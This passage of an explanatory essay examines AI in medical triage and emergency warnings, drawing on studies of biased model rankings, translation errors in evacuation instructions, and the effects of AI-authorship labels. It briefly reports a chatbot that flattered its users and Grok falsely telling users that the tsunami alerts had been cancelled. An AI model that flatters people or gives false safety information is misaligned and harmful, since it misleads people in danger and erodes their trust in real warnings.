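One practical reason for the five-year limit is that predictions over 20 years would be far less reliable. A sick man of 65 may also die within months, while the younger woman can probably wait for another liver. But she may wait through many rounds because somebody else always scores higher. Setting the limit is in effect a judgement about how much a long future is worth, even though it looks like a technical detail. Patients could reasonably expect the public to have debated that judgement before the program went into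 use.

### Language models as triage officers

Unlike SOFA or the liver score, a large language model can rank patients without anyone having stated the weights. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how several models and people chose between imaginary patients. The models weighted some patient characteristics very differently from people. They also rarely gave an undecided answer, even when they could choose to toss a coin, while people did so more often. Several crisis rules use a lottery when patients are equal, so a model that always prefers one of them adds a value judgement that the rules don't contain.

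Further training on a small number of human choices often made the models' decisions, and how often they were undecided, more like people's. This makes the models better at imitating the people in the sample, but it doesn't show that those people were right or that a hospital's patients would agree with them.

Irrelevant details can also affect a model's advice. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only the description of the patient, such as race, income or housing. The recommendations often changed as a result. For example, the models recommended urgent care more often for patients labelled as Black or homeless, and advanced scans more often for those labelled as rich. A points rule that doesn't include income can't give a patient a different score for being labelled as rich.

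Judgments of urgency have something closer to a right answer, because doctors can agree in advance on how urgent a case is. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, on written cases and found that it underestimated the urgency of about half of the emergencies. Newer models may well do better, and developers can measure that improvement, but they can't measure in the same way whether a model was right to prefer one patient over another.

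Once a hospital has agreed on a points rule, applying it takes only addition. A language model could be more useful for finding the six SOFA values in a patient's notes. Missing one of them can put a dying patient in the top priority group. Staff can check each value against the record.

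## Warning and informing the public

A resident who gets a flood warning at midnight must decide from a few lines on a phone whether to leave home. Unlike hospital staff, who have a patient's record, the resident usually has nothing to check the warning against.

In the coastal town waiting for a storm, warning the public involves five tasks. Staff sort incoming reports of rising water, draft a message and translate it. An official decides whether to send it. Afterwards, someone has to answer for it, perhaps to residents, the council or a court.

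### Warnings that people wrote

People working without AI often do these tasks badly. Jeannette Sutton, a sociologist at the University at Albany, told Congress in *Effective Alerts and Warnings* (Sutton, 2025) that a warning should include five things: who is sending it, what the hazard is and could do, where it will strike, when it will strike, and what people should do. Only 8.5% of the alerts that American authorities sent to mobile phones between 2012 and 2022 contained all five.

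A complete message can be short. The town might send this one:

> Harbour County Emergency Management: The sea is likely to flood homes below Mill Street from 11 pm tonight. The water may be too deep to drive through. If you live below Mill Street, leave by 9 pm and go to Hill School.

That is 207 characters. American phone alerts can now hold 360, but many authorities still send 90-character alerts, which tend to delay action because they leave out so much information.

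Officials also use conflicting terms. One county may use "level 3" to tell people to evacuate, while its neighbour uses "Go Status" or "mandatory evacuation". Sutton and her colleagues asked people what "evacuation warning" and "evacuation order" meant, and many couldn't tell which meant to get ready and which meant to leave at once.

In January 2018, a mudslide killed 23 people in Montecito, California, after an unclear evacuation notice (Bittle, 2026, *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*). Officials had ordered evacuation in one part of the area and made it voluntary in another. A resident could easily have taken "voluntary" to mean that staying was safe, though nobody can know how many people a clearer notice would have saved. In 2017, by contrast, an inaccurate map posted on Twitter during a California flood caused an unnecessary mass evacuation, according to Grist's *Extreme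 weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*.

Counties need little training to send phone alerts. One employee has to take a two-hour online course, and one has to show that they can send a message. The monthly test checks only that the software works, so a message reading "Test, Test, Test" is enough to pass. Some warnings also come late or never go out, as Hawes (2025) describes in *Local Officials Have a Powerful Tool to Warn Residents of Emergencies*.

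### Which tasks algorithms do now

Much of the research concerns sorting reports, the task furthest from the public. Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes a language model that labels social media posts by type of event, whether they contain useful information, and the kind of humanitarian need. Its developers tested it on human-labelled posts from several disasters. The tool is still under development, and nobody has used it during a live disaster.

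A wrong label may do little harm if staff still look through the rest, as with the list of emergency calls in Wales. Ranking posts by urgency would be riskier, especially in a town where people speak several languages. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) had language models rate the urgency of the same situations in different languages. In one case, ratings from Llama 3.2, a small free model, ran from "not urgent" to "critical" depending on the language, while human raters gave the same answer each time. Larger models may be more consistent, but a county should still test its tool in every language its residents use.

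Most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI for drafting, but Bittle reports that experts believe many use it anyway. It could certainly help with jargon. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, gives a mock alert about a chemical leak that tells everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols". A chatbot could rewrite this in seconds to tell people near the leak to go indoors and stay there.

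Simpler software could fix much of this too. Its wording would be less graceful, but it can't invent a hazard. *The Warning Lexicon*, which Sutton helped to write, offers ready-made wording for 48 hazards and 112 statements about how people can protect themselves. Her team also built a program that guides officials through the five parts of a complete message, and trained more than 500 emergency managers to use it before the federal contract ended in May 2025.

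Translation is already partly automated. The US National Weather Service uses AI to translate forecasts and warnings into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. MeriTalk's *NWS Scales Back AI Weather Translations Amid Funding, Planning Gaps* reports that each translation takes about a minute, and that 36 local offices and the National Hurricane Center offer the service. But the translations are hard for residents to find because they are on a separate website behind several menus. A lapsed contract interrupted the service in April 2025, and the new contract cut its funding by 40%.

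Nearly every warning still requires an official to decide whether to send it. Earthquake alerts on the American west coast are an exception because, as with Japan's trains, there is no time for a person to decide. After an official approves a warning, software delivers it, and delivery can also fail. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, an alert meant for a small area went to the whole county. Good Morning America reports that three days into the emergency, officials were still so puzzled that they wrote to a general mailbox at the federal communications regulator for help.

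Sending an alert also affects later warnings, because people who get too many alerts may switch them off. Suppose a state sends an irrelevant alert to ten million phones at 3 a.m., and one owner in a thousand turns alerts off. Ten thousand people will then miss the next flood warning, even if another county or state sends it. This loss is part of the evacuation rule's cost of acting, C, but most of it falls on agencies that had no say in the decision. An algorithm could estimate how many people will opt out, but it takes a value judgement to decide how much annoyance is worth accepting to reach a few more people in danger.

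### The Alabama graphic

In October 2026, as Hurricane Isaias threatened the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic that would make local people take the risk seriously. He published the graphic, which showed where a "sting jet" might hit the coast. A sting jet is a narrow stream of violent wind that descends within some storms, usually winter storms at cooler latitudes. A meteorologist saw the graphic and called Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama. "It did what he wanted it to do", Myers told Bittle, but the meteorology was wrong.

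The manager had the authority to warn his county, and he presumably looked at the graphic before publishing it. But he may not have had the knowledge of meteorology needed to recognise the error. He could have avoided it by giving the chatbot the official forecast and asking only for clearer wording. Instead, he let it do the analysis as well as the drafting, when he needed help only with the drafting. The National Hurricane Center also relied heavily on AI for Isaias, but its specialists could judge the model by its measured errors over a season, and there was no such record for the chatbot's graphic.

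Chatbots also reach the public with no official involved. During the Pacific tsunami alerts of July 2025, the social network X's chatbot, Grok, wrongly told users that the alerts had been cancelled, as Beaty (2025) recounts in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*.

### A doorway in Spanish

Translation errors are harder for officials to catch, because they may not read the language. Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026), in *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, had ChatGPT translate an Australian government's earthquake instructions into Chinese and Spanish. They picked out passages that looked doubtful and asked native speakers, all translation students, what they would do.

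The English earthquake instructions tell people not to shelter in a doorway unless it is strong enough to bear a load. ChatGPT translated "doorway" as the Spanish word for "door", and only 44% of the Spanish speakers understood the instruction. Others thought they shouldn't open a door or walk through one. The Chinese phrase for "drop to the ground" could mean lying face down, which is dangerous in an earthquake, and about half of the answers were wrong.

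Ayvazyan and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to list the features of good warnings in each language and revise its translations to match. This corrected the Spanish translation of "doorway" but left the Chinese translation of "drop" unchanged. The test made the translations look worse than they were, because the researchers had kept the doubtful passages and cut much of the rest. ChatGPT also improved between October 2024 and April 2025, when it translated "doorway" correctly without extra instructions, though the problem with "drop" remained.

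The most worrying result is that the human check often failed. The students also revised the translations by hand, with the English original in front of them, and only 13% of the Spanish speakers changed the doorway phrase. Most had misread the phrase themselves, so they saw nothing to correct. Of those who had left it alone, 30% then rejected ChatGPT's correct revision as unjustified, which is under-reliance. Among the Chinese speakers, 44% made the opposite mistake and preferred ChatGPT's revised doorway instruction to their own, although ChatGPT's was still ambiguous. Ayvazyan and colleagues suspect that its fluent style hid the vagueness.

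These were students, and professional translators would probably catch more. But many languages have few professionals available at midnight, and software often translates those languages worst. Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested four freely available systems on COVID-19 texts in 30 languages. Quality was especially poor for several African and Asian languages, and translation out of English was worse than translation into it. A county using such a system would therefore get better translations of residents' messages than of its own warnings. The scores measure how closely a translation matches a human one, so they don't directly show whether a reader would take the right action.

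Another approach is to have a model write each warning directly in the reader's language instead of translating it. *CrisiLangs* (2026) provides training material for this in English, Italian, Bulgarian, German and Greek, with warnings that native speakers adapted. An official would still be approving a text she can't read.

### When readers know that AI wrote it

A good warning could fail if people ignored it because a machine wrote it. Experiments on whether this happens have had mixed results, partly because they measured different things.

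AI labels lower people's ratings of some messages. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that nearly 5,000 British and American participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether or not they were true and whether a person or an AI had written them. The drop was a third as large as for headlines labelled "false", and occurred because people assumed that AI had written the whole headline with no human supervision. The University of Kansas' *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content* reports a similar penalty for companies' statements about a crisis. But in an experiment described in Florida State University's *SCOM Assistant Professor Publishes Article on AI-Scripted Responses to Crises*, participants did not necessarily mind a crisis response with an AI label.

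Ratings may not predict what people do. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. According to PsyPost, the arguments shifted opinions by almost ten points, and labeling them as AI-generated made no significant difference, even though most participants believed the label. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. A plain notice that the chatbot was an AI changed none of the ratings. Stronger warnings lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on whether people took the chatbot's advice.

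The experiment closest to a public warning is *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), in which 1,500 people read public health messages. Those who learned at the start that AI had written the message found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information. Those who found out only afterwards trusted the organisation much less. People who were never told did not suspect AI. An agency that hides its use of AI may therefore get better results from one message but lose trust when people find out, as they probably will if it is a government body.

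None of these experiments measured whether people left their homes. A family that smells smoke may care less about who wrote the alert than a participant reading headlines for a small payment does. The family may also look for confirmation before leaving, as people often do, and doubt about the source could lengthen that search.

### Comfort from a machine

The effect of a label is clearest when people want sympathy. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, gave people AI-written replies to their emotional experiences and labelled each as written by a person or an AI. People rated the same kind of reply as more empathic and supportive when they thought it came from a person. Ratings fell if they suspected that the "person" had used AI. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports that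 the nine experiments had more than 6,000 participants, some of whom were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply.

The gap came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. A message that tells people where to find clean water expresses neither, so an AI label should weaken it much less, though the label may greatly weaken a call to somebody whose house has burned down.

In February 2023, after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, an office of the education college at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee emailed the college's students about looking after one another. A line at the end disclosed that the text was a paraphrase from ChatGPT. Students were offended, and an associate dean apologised the next day for poor judgement. The students objected to the lack of care, so a better-written email would not have answered their complaint.

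If the office had left out that last line, probably few students would have guessed that AI wrote the message. In Samoa News' *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive was written by AI*, Andras Molnar describes experiments with more than 1,300 Americans. Participants called senders lazy and insincere when they knew that AI had written a message such as an apology. When nobody mentioned authorship, they judged the sender as favourably as if a person had written it. Senders who disclose their use of AI are therefore usually judged more harshly than those who hide it.

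In two later experiments, Molnar and his colleagues found that people doubted AI-written thanks and friendliness but took AI-written hostility as seriously as hostility written by people, according to WEMU's *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (2026). Molnar suggests that people look for the problem in a negative message and for the motive in a positive one. If the same holds for warnings, people would discount an AI-written alert less than an AI-written message of condolence. But a flood alert is bad news without being hostile, and nobody seems to have tested whether the finding applies to such alerts.

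### What a person adds

Better wording is no longer a good reason to insist on a human writer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams were more likely to gain on open-ended tasks such as drafting, and AI now often drafts well alone. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In a study of scam emails and texts, AI-written messages fooled people about 28% of the time and human-written ones 21%, according to KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*.

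Researchers in Austin, Texas, ran AI-written and human-written Facebook advertisements about preparing for emergencies. Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025) reports that the AI-written ones caused more concern and that people often found them more credible, while the human-written ones made people feel safer. The article gives no figures, and a click or a comment doesn't show that anyone prepared for an emergency. Persuasive warnings also carry a risk, because a false alarm does more damage when more people believe it.

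The case for a person therefore has to rest on authority, sincerity, local relationships and accountability, and these are not equally strong.

People obey an evacuation order but not a stranger's post because the order carries the authority of the office that issued it, regardless of who typed the message. People on the west coast already take cover when an automatic earthquake alert arrives, even though no official has approved it. Residents will always need to know that a warning is genuine, especially now that they can get conflicting accounts from chatbots and fake videos. But the expectation that an official should approve each warning is partly a habit, and it could fade for hazards where automatic warnings build up a good record.

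Sincerity is a lasting reason for a person to write a narrower set of messages, such as condolences, but it matters little in a tornado warning. A condolence tells the bereaved that somebody has thought about them, which isn't true if a program sent it unattended. But people have long accepted sympathy cards with somebody else's verse, so long as a friend chose and signed the card, and they may come to accept AI's words on similar terms. Molnar found that frequent AI users penalised disclosed AI use slightly less than people who rarely or never used AI, which is a weak sign of change.

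Local relationships matter most for people whom official messages don't reach. Melbourne residents speak more than 270 languages at home, and Ayvazyan and colleagues describe how community mediators there retold machine-translated health messages in ways their neighbours could use, often on video. A neighbour can also answer questions and notice that an old man has no way of leaving. But some minority communities prefer machine translation to an interpreter they don't know. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,049 people in which warning labels on false news worked best when they were credited to AI, but only among people who distrusted news organisations. An official's name on a warning could conceivably do harm among residents who distrust the county.

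Accountability is the most durable of the four. A chatbot can't lose its job, appear before an inquiry or suffer any loss by apologising, so the responsibility arguments about ventilators also apply to warnings. Spanish students in the translation study raised this themselves, thinking of the warnings that came too late in the 2024 Valencia floods. One argued that people who write warnings "must have some stakes in it". Somebody must accept responsibility for the message and have a fair chance of finding its mistakes, even if no person writes every word.

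### Making the signature count

Human approval can make people receive a message more favorably even when it doesn't improve the content. If Altay and Gilardi are right that readers dislike AI labels because they assume nobody supervised the AI, a note such as "Drafted with AI, checked by county staff." should reduce that dislike. The note takes up 41 characters, about a ninth of a phone alert. An agency could instead publish its AI policy before the storm season and keep the alert for the five things people need. Either approach would need testing, since neither study measured how such a notice affects responses to an evacuation warning.

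Approval doesn't always improve the content either. In an experiment with 4,293 American voters, short AI-written articles reduced belief in false claims about elections by 0.55 points on a ten-point scale. WashU (2026) reports that once experts had refined the instructions for the AI, articles with further human review worked no better than those without it. The experts seem to have helped most before the AI wrote anything. But the experiment measured belief, and a warning with a serious mistake, such as the wrong street, could be just as persuasive as a correct one.

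Checking also takes time. Ayvazyan and colleagues report that AI cut the time the Weather Service's Spanish-speaking forecasters needed to translate a hurricane product from an hour to less than ten minutes. If the coastal town issued 12 updates a day in five languages and spent ten minutes on each translation, the checks would take ten hours. Ayvazyan and colleagues favour writing and translating templates before any emergency. Professional translators and local speakers could then discuss terms such as "doorway" in spring, and on the night of the storm staff would only have to check the street names, the times and the address of the shelter.
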